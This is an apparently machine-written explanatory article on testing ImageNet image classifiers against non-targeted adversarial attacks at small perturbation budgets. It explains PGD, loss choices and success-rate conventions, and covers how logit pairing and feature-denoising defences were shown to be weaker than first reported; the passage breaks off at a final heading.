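# Testing ImageNet classifiers against non-targeted attacks at small perturbation sizes, and how input-transformation defences were broken

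## What a robustness test on ImageNet measures

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "minivan" or "whippet". A robustness test measures how often the label is still right after an attacker has altered the photograph to make the classifier fail. The alterations are small, often too small for a person to notice, but they nearly always make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call a photograph altered in this way an adversarial example. Many researchers have proposed defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that others soon showed most defence papers to be wrong, usually because their tests were too weak to find the defences' failures.

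The photographs come from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that became the standard benchmark for object recognition through a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's classification data, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. The classes have not changed since 2012. Because the test labels are private, researchers mostly report results on the validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. The contest ranked entries by how often the true label was among a classifier's five best guesses. Robustness tests use the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the single best guess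 is right. Some classes are similar (120 are dog breeds), so some wrong labels are worse mistakes than others.

### The attacker's two goals

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label and $c(x)$ for the label the classifier gives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image $x'$ that lies close to $x$ by some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. There are two versions of "wrong":

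$$\text{non-targeted: } c(x') \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } c(x') = t, \text{ for one chosen } t \neq y$$

A non-targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the model assigns the image to any of the 999 incorrect classes, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen class, so non-targeted attacks are harder to defend against.

Labels jump from one class to another, and a jump gives an attacker nothing to climb. Attacks therefore work on a loss $\ell$, a smooth number that grows as the classifier does worse. With $\delta$ for the change to the image and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, write the non-targeted attack as

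$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

A targeted attack instead minimises the loss computed with $t$ in the place of $y$.

Papers differ in how they count images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. In this report, robust accuracy counts these as errors, because the attacker doesn't need to change them. A model with 76% accuracy on unmodified images therefore cannot have a robust accuracy above 76%. Some papers test only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which raises their figures even when the model and attack are the same.

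### The budget, and the units it comes in

Attacks are usually limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$, the largest change made to any single value. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of $\epsilon = 2$ lets the attacker change each value by up to 2 in either direction. An image at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

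*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model to explain how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. For $n = 150{,}528$ and $\epsilon = 2/255$, the shift is about $1{,}180\,m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are equal in size, it typically shifts the output by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $3\,m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and the attack they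 built on that assumption worked on a wide variety of models.

Papers state budgets on two scales, and the factor between them is 255.

| Levels out of 255 | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0078 |
| 4 | 0.0157 |
| 8 | 0.0314 |
| 16 | 0.0627 |

Athalye and colleagues use the 0–1 scale and give their budget of 0.031 as 8/256, where most others would write 8/255, but the difference is harmless. Rescaling can cause a larger error. Many networks rescale the pixels again before using them, and a budget stated after that step corresponds to a different change in the original pixels. For example, the caption of the best-known picture in the field, a panda that a network called GoogLeNet stops recognising, gives $\epsilon = 0.007$. That would be 1.8 levels on the 0–1 scale, but Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it is one level, measured after GoogLeNet's own conversion.

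*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on people with perturbation budgets $\epsilon$ from 2 to 16. It describes casual viewers as seeing the same object as before and taking the perturbation, if they notice it at all, for irrelevant noise. Yet when participants had unlimited time to pick the more cat-like of two altered versions of one photograph, they slightly favoured the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat", and this preference grew with $\epsilon$. Neither choice contradicts what the photograph plainly shows, so the result does not undermine the test's assumption that a change of 2 leaves the true label unchanged.

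Real attackers need not respect an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to prove a claim wrong, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. But robustness at $\epsilon = 2$ is no evidence that a model can also handle rotated images or stickers on a road sign.

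### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard attack within this budget took shape over three papers. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed one full-size step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little. Ordinary training computes gradients for the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced the single step with several small ones and clipped the image back into the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began the climb from a random point, and the result goes by the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial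 Attacks and Defences Competition*, grumble that the name is confusing, because the earlier iterative attack also uses the gradient and also projects. They are right, but the name stuck.) The procedure is:

1. Add to every pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$.
2. Run the network on the altered image, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.
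3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and to the legal range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, $K$ times in all.

With $\epsilon = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the settings that Shafahi and colleagues used on ImageNet, a pixel value of 100 might move to 100.6 at the random start. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 101.6. If it is positive again, the second step would raise the value to 102.6, but clipping brings it back to 102. If the sign then flips because the other 150,527 values have also moved and changed the gradient, the value drops to 101.

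PGD-$K$ means PGD with $K$ steps. $K$ determines both the attack's strength and how much compute it takes, since each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD-100 on all 50,000 validation images takes five million forward and five million backward passes, so many researchers test on a random thousand images instead. The 2016 paper used far fewer steps. Its rule of thumb was to use the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives between two and three steps at $\epsilon = 2$.

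PGD may miss the worst point within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks there and each run of the attack climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the peaks were far apart but had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that some isolated higher peak might exist. This is decent evidence for plain networks on the two datasets of tiny images they tested, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). It is not evidence about a network with a JPEG compressor in front of it, where the gradient may not exist.

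### Which loss to climb

A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit $z_j$, and turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Mądry and his co-authors used this one. The other common choice is the margin loss, the true class's logit minus the best of the others:

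$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

It falls below zero exactly when the classifier gets the image wrong, so here the attacker minimises. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, preferred it because logits respond to the pixels in a more nearly linear way than probabilities do. (Anyone copying their update rule should check the sign: the printed formula adds the gradient, although the problem as they state it is a minimisation.)

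Cross-entropy and margin loss can give different pictures of an attack's progress. Suppose an attack cuts the true class's probability to 5% and spreads the other 95% evenly over the remaining 999 classes. Cross-entropy has risen from nearly zero to 3, but the classifier is still right because every other class has less than 0.1%. Cross-entropy also barely changes while the classifier is confident. With a single serious competing class, halving the true class's logit lead from 18 to 9 raises cross-entropy by about 0.0001, while the margin loss falls by 9.

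### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the outcomes of random draws made at test time. For example, if a defence resizes each image by a random amount, the attacker knows the distribution of sizes but not the next draw. A black-box attacker does not know the model. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who can send the model images and see its outputs from those who cannot.

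Grey-box is a looser term for settings between white-box and black-box. In the ImageNet defence papers, it mostly means that the attacker knows the underlying network but not the defence around it. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the undefended network and then tries them on the defended one, which is called a transfer attack. Kurakin and his co-authors put the share of examples that still work on the second model at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. A defence that withstands a transfer attack may therefore be strong, or may merely differ from the model used to compute the examples. The labels in papers can also mislead. The paper on one of the three defences broken in 2018 reported a transfer attack from the undefended network as its "white-box" evaluation.

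A defence should be judged in the white-box case, because one that works only while it is secret will stop working once it is published. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit

Uesato and colleagues set out what a test of this kind estimates. The quantity of interest is the adversarial risk, the expected loss when every image takes its worst form within the budget:

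$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(x', y)\Big]$$

Here $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then $L$ is the share of images $x$ for which the classifier mislabels at least one image in $N_\epsilon(x)$, and $1 - L$ is the true robust accuracy.

Nobody can compute that supremum for a large network. Even if each value may take only the five whole numbers within 2 of the original, there are up to $5^{150{,}528}$ candidates per image. What a researcher can compute is the loss at the one point that a particular attack $f$ returns:

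$$\hat{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x, y),\, y)\big]$$

Uesato et al. call this the surrogate risk. The point $f(x,y)$ is in $N_\epsilon(x)$, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst loss in the set, and $\hat{L}(f) \le L$ for every attack. Errors in ordinary test accuracy go in both directions and average out, but an attack can only understate the risk or match it. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

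They call the gap, $L - \hat{L}(f)$, the model's obscurity to the attack $f$. The same model can have high obscurity to one attack and low obscurity to another. Since $L is unknown, the gap is too, but any stronger attack $g$ gives a lower bound. Because $L \ge \hat{L}(g)$, the obscurity to $f$ is at least $\hat{L}(g) - \hat{L}(f)$. For one denoising defence this bound was 75 percentage points, since accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack and 0% under PGD on the complete system.

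One successful attack within the budget is enough to show that a defence fails, but failed attacks can't prove that it holds, however many are tried. A mathematical proof can give a lower limit on accuracy under attack, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that proofs on ImageNet covered only small perturbations. The upper limit found by attacks applies strictly to the images tested. Extending it from a random sample of 1,000 to other images introduces sampling error, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

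### Chance level

The natural baseline for an accuracy of 1% under attack is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer, such as "goldfish". It is right on the 50 goldfish among the 50,000 validation images, so its accuracy is 0.1%. No attack can lower that accuracy at any perturbation size, because the classifier's answer doesn't depend on the pixels.

A large enough perturbation can also push accuracy to 0.1% or lower. As Carlini et al. point out, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ on the 0–1 scale can turn every photograph into the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image one label, so it is right for at most one of the 1,000 classes. At $\epsilon = 2$ on the 0–255 scale, the object is still plainly visible. A network that scores below 0.1% there is still responding to the image, but the attacker's changes are steering it to wrong labels.

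## Why non-targeted attacks are harder to defend against

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, so for any classifier and perturbation size, true robust accuracy against non-targeted attacks can't exceed true robust accuracy against targeted ones. The size of the gap depends on the model and has to be measured.

### The union of 999 targeted attacks

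Fix a classifier and a budget $\epsilon$. For each class $t$, let $D_t$ be the set of test images that belong to some other class and that the attacker can turn into $t$, meaning that at least one point within $\epsilon$ of the image gets the label $t$. The non-targeted attacker wins on the union of these sets:

$$D = \bigcup_{t} D_t, \qquad P(D) \ge P(D_t) \ \text{ for every } t.$$

True robust accuracy is $1 - P(D)$ against the non-targeted attacker and $1 - P(D_t)$ against one who wants class $t$, so the non-targeted figure is never higher. This holds even if the tester picks a different target for each image, because any image that can be perturbed into its target class within the budget is also in $D$. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack are in $D$ too, because a perturbation of zero is within the budget.

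A defence that stops 99% of randomly targeted attacks could have a non-targeted robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 99%. If a perfect attack reaches a randomly drawn target class for a share $p$ of the images, the average image has $999p$ wrong classes within reach, or about ten when $p$ is 1%. Non-targeted robust accuracy is then zero if every image has ten such classes, but 99% if 1% of the images have every wrong class within reach and the rest have none.

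Papers report targeted results in two ways. The success rate is the share of images that end up with the label $t$. Accuracy under targeted attack is the share that still have the right label. If the attack pushes an image into a third class, the classifier is wrong but the attack has missed its target. The bound holds for both measures, because any wrongly labelled point within the budget puts its image in $D$.

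### A worked example

Close to an image $x$, treat each logit as linear, so that $z_j(x+\delta) = z_j(x) + g_j \cdot \delta$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of logit $j$. Class $t$ overtakes the true class $y$ when $(g_t - g_y)\cdot\delta$ exceeds the true class's lead, $z_y(x) - z_t(x)$. As in Goodfellow's linear model, the best change moves every value by $\epsilon$ according to a sign, here that of its entry in $g_t - g_y$. It shifts the difference by $\epsilon\,\|g_t - g_y\|_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values. The smallest budget at which $t$ can draw level is therefore

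$$\epsilon_t = \frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\|g_t - g_y\|_1}.$$

In an example with made-up but reasonable numbers, a classifier is shown a photograph of a whippet. The whippet logit leads that of a similar breed, the Italian greyhound, by 1, and the norm of the gradient difference is 800. The perturbation needed to change the label to Italian greyhound is therefore $1/800 = 0.00125$ on the 0–1 scale, or 0.32 levels out of 255. The whippet logit leads "minivan" by 9, and the norm is 900, so that change needs 0.01, or 2.55 levels. At $\epsilon = 2$ levels, the attacker can close a lead of about 6.3 against the greyhound and about 7.1 against the minivan, which is enough to change the label to Italian greyhound but not to minivan. The defence would therefore pass a targeted test on this image if the target happened to be "minivan", but it would fail a non-targeted test.

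The non-targeted distance is the smallest of the 999 values of $\epsilon_t$, so a single nearby class is enough to make it small. The formula can slightly underestimate the perturbation a targeted attack needs, because it compares the target class only with the true class. At 2.55 levels, the minivan score equals the whippet score, but the Italian greyhound score may be higher than both, in which case the classifier would output "Italian greyhound".

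### How large the gap is on trained networks

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tested targeted and non-targeted attacks on the same models. Their attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers to get as close as possible to the original photograph. For each model and goal, they chose a perturbation budget at which they expected the best attack to leave roughly 50% accuracy, and tested on 1,000 images.

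For ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network, those budgets were 0.0006 for non-targeted attacks and 0.002 for targeted ones on the 0–1 scale, or about 0.15 and 0.51 levels on the 0–255 scale. The attack reached 37.0% in both cases, so the two budgets are comparable. Forcing a particular wrong class required a budget about 3.3 times as large.

They also tested a network trained with a defence called logit pairing, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The budgets were 0.0015 for non-targeted attacks and 0.04 for targeted ones, a 27-fold difference, but they don't correspond to the same accuracy. The best non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 42.5% at 0.0015. The three targeted attacks reduced it to between 0.6% and 1.5% at 0.04, so that budget is far larger than they would need to succeed on half the images.

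A fairer comparison for this model comes from the same paper's attacks under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brendel and colleagues report the median distance to an adversarial example, which is the distance within which the attack succeeds on half the images. For the logit-pairing model, the best attack's median was 0.09 without a target and 0.51 with one, a factor of 5.7. For ResNet-50 it was 0.13 and 0.40, a factor of 3.1, close to the $\ell_\infty$ result. For the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues, the factors were only 1.5 and 1.6. Those datasets have ten classes, so the non-targeted attacker chooses among nine wrong labels instead of 999. The models' training also differed, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

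### Whether confusing two dog breeds counts

Athalye and colleagues wrote that, for a defender, showing robustness to non-targeted attacks is harder than showing robustness to targeted ones. They had good reason to use targeted attacks on ImageNet defences themselves, because a non-targeted attack can succeed by causing a mistake that may not mean much, such as calling a German shepherd a Doberman. They gave each of 1,000 images a random target class and reported the attack's success rate as well as the classifier's accuracy. They considered targeted success the more meaningful measure of an attack because it is harder to achieve.

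*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that attacks computed on one ImageNet network make another network predict a chosen class far less often than they make it predict some wrong class. Many papers on new attacks therefore report only the non-targeted success rate and don't check which classes the images are assigned to. When that rate is high, some of the successes may be images of one breed classified as a similar breed.

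However, ordinary networks also make worse errors than mixing up breeds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 37.0% under targeted attack at about 0.51 levels, a quarter of the budget $\epsilon = 2$. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested attacks at $\epsilon = 16$ aimed at random classes and at the class the network rated least likely. An ordinarily trained network kept the true label in its top five predictions for only 4.4% of the images. If the attack had just swapped two breeds, the right one would usually still have been in the top five.

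If we treat confusion between dog breeds as harmless, 119 of the 999 wrong labels for a photograph of a dog no longer count as errors, but a defence must still keep the image from being classified as any of the other 880. A random-target test checks only one label, and for a dog photograph that label is another breed about 12% of the time, which is the kind of mistake the test was supposed to exclude. A better way to ignore trivial mistakes is to group similar classes and run a non-targeted attack that counts only errors between groups. This gives a higher accuracy than the usual non-targeted test because confusion within a group no longer counts as an error.

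### Why aiming at many classes can beat aiming at none

The union argument assumes perfect attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that, in practice, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single non-targeted attack. Many non-targeted attacks search for a perturbation that lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, whereas targeted attacks search for one that raises its confidence in a particular wrong answer.

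A non-targeted attacker using the margin loss looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest wrong logit the biggest lead over the true one. The order of the two maximisations makes no difference to the answer:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{t \ne y}\ (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\ \max_{\delta}\ (z_t - z_y).$$

The left side is one search on a complicated surface, while the right side is 999 searches on simpler surfaces, from which the attacker keeps the best result. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call the procedure on the right MultiTargeted. It is still a non-targeted attack because it succeeds on an image if any of the searches finds any wrong label.

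A gradient search can fail on the left and succeed on the right even in one dimension. Say there are three classes, class 0 is correct, and the attacker may choose any $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. Let

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.2\,\delta .$$

Class 1 is still 0.2 behind the correct class at $\delta = 1$, but class 2 is 0.2 ahead of it at $\delta = -1$, so the classifier makes an error there. A direct search starting at $\delta = 0.3$ misses this error. Class 1 is the closer rival at that point ($-0.76$ against $-1.36$), so the search moves right and stops at $\delta = 1$. Half of all random starting points end this way, so two restarts find the error only 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always find it.

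Gowal and colleagues built an example of the same kind, then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. That fell to 92.39% where only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. With more classes, PGD also did worse as fewer wrong classes were within reach. A good defence puts wrong classes out of reach, so ordinary PGD is weaker on the models that most need a strong test.

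They also proved that MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack if it runs once for each wrong class and the logits are linear throughout the perturbation budget. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear, and a gradient search on a linear function over a box can't get stuck. The largest of these differences is convex, so it can have separate peaks at many corners of the box, where a gradient search can get stuck. Deep networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained ones tend to be nearly linear close to their training images.

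The benefit of MultiTargeted varies by model. With equal numbers of gradient computations, it lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model only from 44.51% to 44.05%. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), measured accuracy was 56.30% under MultiTargeted and 61.10% under tuned non-targeted PGD. More restarts hadn't closed that gap, since 1,000 restarts of 100 steps did slightly worse than 20 restarts of 200 steps.

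The choice of search can even change which model looks better. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which penalises a network for being non-linear near its training images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had higher accuracy than their method under a direct non-targeted attack (53.96% to 52.99%) but lower accuracy under the multi-targeted version (48.79% to 51.13%).

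Croce and Hein (2020) made the broadest comparison of targeted and non-targeted attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. They ran one gradient attack on dozens of defended models, once without a target and once against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by 0.4 to 12.5 percentage points. An adversarially trained ImageNet model at $\epsilon = 4$ had 32.0% accuracy under the non-targeted version and 27.7% under the targeted one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted version had nine runs per image and the other had five, but Gowal et al. equalised the computation and saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

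MNIST is the exception in both papers. Croce and Hein found that the targeted version did worse on six of nine MNIST models. Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 88.21% with ordinary PGD and 88.43% with MultiTargeted. They attribute this to the model being far from linear near the test images, so that using the computation for more restarts of a single loss works better than dividing it among classes.

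Trying all 999 target classes on ImageNet, with 20 restarts of 200 steps each, takes about four million gradient computations per image. A few targets seem to be enough, though. On three ImageNet models at $\epsilon = 16$, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD even when it targeted only the two highest-scoring classes. The linear formula suggests that this works because the correct class has only a small lead over high-scoring classes, so they are usually among the nearest.

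### Adversarial Logit Pairing

In March 2018 Kannan and colleagues reported the first substantial robustness on ImageNet against a many-step white-box attack. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added a penalty for any difference between the logits of a clean image $x_i$ and those of its attacked copy $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

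Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $f$ returns the logits, $d$ measures the distance between logits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. At $\epsilon = 16$, the reported accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

All of these figures are for targeted attacks, and the adversarial training used only targeted attacks too. Kannan and her co-authors justified this by citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who recommended targeted attacks because a non-targeted attack can succeed merely by making a classifier confuse similar dog breeds. But that advice was meant for attackers, and a defence should be tested against non-targeted attacks because they are harder to defend against. The attacks Kannan and her co-authors used also had at most 10 steps.

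Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the model that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of steps in the team's own evaluation code from the default 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. With their own PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, the targeted attack made the model predict the random target for 98.6% of the images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level.

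At $\epsilon = 16$, the defence failed even against targeted attacks, the goal its inventors had chosen, once somebody ran the attack for long enough. Dropping the target lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point, so the targeted goal wasn't what had hidden the weakness. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found it bumpier than an ordinary network's, so gradient descent needed more steps to make progress. Kannan and her co-authors accepted the attack result for the released model but said that the numbers in their paper, including the 27.9%, came from different models, which they hadn't released.

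Whether an attack was targeted mattered more at smaller perturbation sizes. In tests by Brendel and his co-authors, a non-targeted attack at 0.38 levels fooled the logit-pairing model on more than half the images. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a targeted attack needed 5.7 times the distance of a non-targeted one. Testing with only targeted attacks would have overestimated the model's robustness, even with many steps.

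Engstrom and his co-authors also suspected that training on targeted attacks weakened the defence. Adversarial training is supposed to prepare a network for the worst image within the perturbation budget, the one with the highest loss on the true label. Kannan's training attack instead searched for the image that most resembled one chosen class, which is usually a different and less damaging image. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other changes, such as the use of clean images in training.

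### Feature Denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) avoided the earlier mistake with the step count in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They noticed that a small change to the pixels causes large, noisy changes in a network's internal features, so they inserted four blocks into ResNet-152 to smooth these out. At each location, a block computes a weighted average of the features at all locations, with more weight on similar ones, and adds a processed version of it to the original features. They trained the whole network only on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 16$ towards random targets, and they tested it against random targets too.

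| Attack at ε = 16 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | The same with denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| Random target, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Random target, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so it had more or less converged, and 42.6% looks like a sound measurement of robustness to random targets. But running the attack for 1,000 steps towards "minivan" doesn't test whether the same image could easily have been misclassified as "Italian greyhound".

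When Qin and colleagues attacked the published network without a target, on 1,000 images at the same $\epsilon = 16$, its accuracy fell below 8%, as did that of every other model they tried at that budget. Most of the images that had survived an attack toward a random target could be pushed into some other wrong class. Testing with random targets had therefore missed most of the network's weakness, which was not the case with logit pairing.

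The advantage of the denoising blocks also disappeared when Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted on both of Xie's networks at $\epsilon = 16$. They found the two equally robust, although the denoising network had still been ahead under ordinary non-targeted PGD. They suggest that the blocks reduce the number of wrong classes within reach of an image, so a random target is less likely to be reachable and a direct non-targeted search is more likely to head towards a class it can't reach. On this account, the blocks shrank many of the sets $D_t$ but left their union $D$ about the same size. Gowal's team stressed that this doesn't contradict Xie's results, which concern random targets. They also called the networks' robustness to non-targeted attacks "non-trivial", which is generous for an accuracy below 8%, even though chance is 0.1%.

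Xie's networks held up much better against black-box attackers, who couldn't inspect them. For 46.4% of images, the denoising network gave the correct label under all five of the best attacks from a 2017 competition, at $\epsilon = 32$, twice the perturbation size used in training. A similar network won the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. Yet the same design can score below 8% against a white-box attack at $\epsilon = 16$ that is free to cause any wrong label.

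## Testing an undefended model first

Before attacking a defence, a tester should run the same attack on the undefended network. This shows whether the attack works and gives the accuracy that the defence has to beat.

An attack can fail because the test is set up wrongly. If a tester sets $\epsilon$ to 2/255 in code that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, the attacker can move each value by only 0.008 of a level, and accuracy hardly drops. This mistake would make a defence look excellent, but it stands out on an undefended model, which should lose nearly all its accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ on the 0–255 scale. The opposite mistake, setting $\epsilon = 2$ on the 0–1 scale, is harder to notice, because the attacker can replace the whole photograph and the near-zero accuracy looks like the expected result. A tester can catch this by checking the largest pixel change in the images that the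 attack returns.

An attack can also be too weak even if its code has no bugs. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) attacked two undefended networks on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them. At $\epsilon = 8$, Goodfellow's one-step attack left both with more than 80% accuracy. Ten smaller steps within the same perturbation limit left the ResNet-50 with 4% and the transformer with 1%. Anyone who tested a defence with only the one-step attack might have credited it with the 80% robust accuracy that the undefended network already had.

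### ResNet-50 at ε = 2

Shafahi and colleagues ran non-targeted PGD on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 2$ and a step size of 1. Their accuracies convert to whole numbers of images out of the 50,000 in the validation set:

| Attack | Accuracy | Images still right | Wrong, as a share of all images | Broken, as a share of images right before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.038% | 38,019 | 23.96% | 0% |
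| PGD-10 | 0.166% | 83 | 99.83% | 99.78% |
| PGD-50 | 0.052% | 26 | 99.95% | 99.93% |
| PGD-100 | 0.036% | 18 | 99.96% | 99.95% |

Ten steps break all but 83 of the 38,019 correct answers. Fifty steps break another 57, and 100 steps break 8 more. With these settings a pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in four steps, so even PGD-10 has enough steps to correct some early moves in the wrong direction.

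These figures are the baseline for any defence that uses this network at this budget. A defence with 1% accuracy under PGD-100 would get 500 images right instead of 18. That is 28 times as many, but the gain is less than one percentage point and has no practical use. The difference in percentage points is therefore less misleading than the ratio, provided that both models are tested with the same attack on the same images.

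### Two meanings of attack success

Many papers report an attack's success rate instead of the classifier's accuracy, and they don't all divide by the same number. Write $a$ for the accuracy before the attack and $r$ for the accuracy after it. One rate is the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, and the other is the share of its correct answers that the attack breaks:

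$$E = 1 - r, \qquad\qquad S = 1 - \frac{r}{a}.$$

The second formula assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. For PGD-50, $E$ is $1 - 0.00052$, or 99.95%, and $S$ is $1 - 0.00052/0.76038$, or 99.93%. The two are almost equal here because $r$ is close to zero.

The difference between $E$ and $S$ matters much more when the attack is weak or the model is robust. An attack that changes nothing has an $E$ of 24% on this ResNet-50, since the network already gets that many images wrong, but its $S$ is zero. Or suppose a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 570 of those, leaving 190 correct. One paper could report this as 81% success and another as 75%, and readers might think the first had the better attack. A reader who subtracts the 75% from 100% would also conclude that the model has 25% robust accuracy, when it has 19%.

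Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) use both denominators in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They divide the number of successful non-targeted attacks by the number of images the classifier got right before the attack, but divide the number of successful targeted attacks by the total number of images. They state this clearly, but somebody who copies the two rates into one table could easily miss the difference.

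Measuring attack success only on the images a network originally classified correctly can even reverse a ranking. Under PGD-100, two of the adversarially trained networks that Shafahi and colleagues tested had robust accuracies of 43.4% and 40.0%, but the attack caused the first to misclassify 32.7% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 31.2% for the second. The second network looks better by that measure because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. Measuring robust accuracy over all images avoids this problem.

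### How accuracy can fall below chance

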